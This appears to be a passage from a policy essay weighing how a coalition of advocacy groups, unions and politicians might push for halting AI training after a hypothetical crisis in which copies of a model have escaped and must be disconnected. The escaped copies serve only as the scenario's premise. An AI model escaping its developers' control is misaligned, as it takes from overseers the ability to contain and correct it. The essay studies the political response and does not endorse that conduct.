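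### If the groups had months

More time would allow a proper investigation, but the groups could also fight over who should run it. Ethics scholars might not trust a team drawn entirely from the safety field, especially one that worked inside the company for a few days. A team with members from both fields would take longer to set up, but its findings would be harder to dismiss.

The groups could unite over who is at fault. The company involved would be tempted to blame its model, and most of the groups already reject that excuse. Ethics scholars want someone held responsible for the harm, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration says AI must not be a "liability shield". Cody Maynard, the conservative who proposed Oklahoma's ban on AI personhood, could agree with Gebru on this.

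The groups would disagree again over what else to stop. Safety advocates would want companies to stop training stronger models, and opponents of data centers would want to stop construction too. An electrician would lose very little pay if construction stopped for a few days, but could lose half a year's wages if it stopped for six months. A longer halt would also give the company time to offer the building trades guaranteed work. If the copies were as useful to people as they were profitable, some people might defend them.

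Hawks would ask each month whether China had stopped. A joint halt might satisfy many of them, but negotiating one could take longer than the crisis. Meanwhile, the states would pass their own rules, and Congress would argue again over whether to preempt them.

The slow version could therefore be harder for the coalition, even though it gives people more time. Public attention would probably fade between disclosures. In 2026 it took a resignation in September to bring political attention back to a danger that OpenAI had disclosed in July.

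### Agreeing to stop and agreeing on what comes next

In a severe crisis, almost all the groups could support a single demand to disconnect the escaped copies and train nothing stronger until investigators report. In 2026 they didn't agree on any one demand. Sanders wanted a pause and a permanent ban, the employees wanted the means to slow down, and the public interest groups wanted an inquiry. A more frightening event might have made them agree, but it wouldn't have given them a plan for ending the halt in training.

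Each group might support a halt for its own reasons and want something different in return for ending it. The building trades might want guaranteed work, artists might want payment, and parents might want rules on chatbots. A company that wanted to resume training could grant these requests one at a time, and each satisfied group would have less reason to defend the halt. Safety researchers might eventually be left defending it almost alone, because they would want proof that people could control the system, which a company can't simply grant.

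The groups could reduce this risk by agreeing on a few conditions tied to the danger itself. For example, training could resume once inspectors had accounted for every copy and the company had shown that it could stop its other systems. Artists and unions would pursue their remaining demands separately. They would lose some leverage, so they would need a reason to agree, such as a promise of help with those demands later.

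Someone would also have to decide when the company had met the conditions. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, names nobody to judge whether its conditions for lifting the ban have been met. AI companies have too much to gain from a favorable answer to be the judge, and much of the coalition would distrust a panel that the president chose alone. A panel acceptable to nurses, evangelicals and retired admirals might take months to assemble, so it would be better to start before the crisis.
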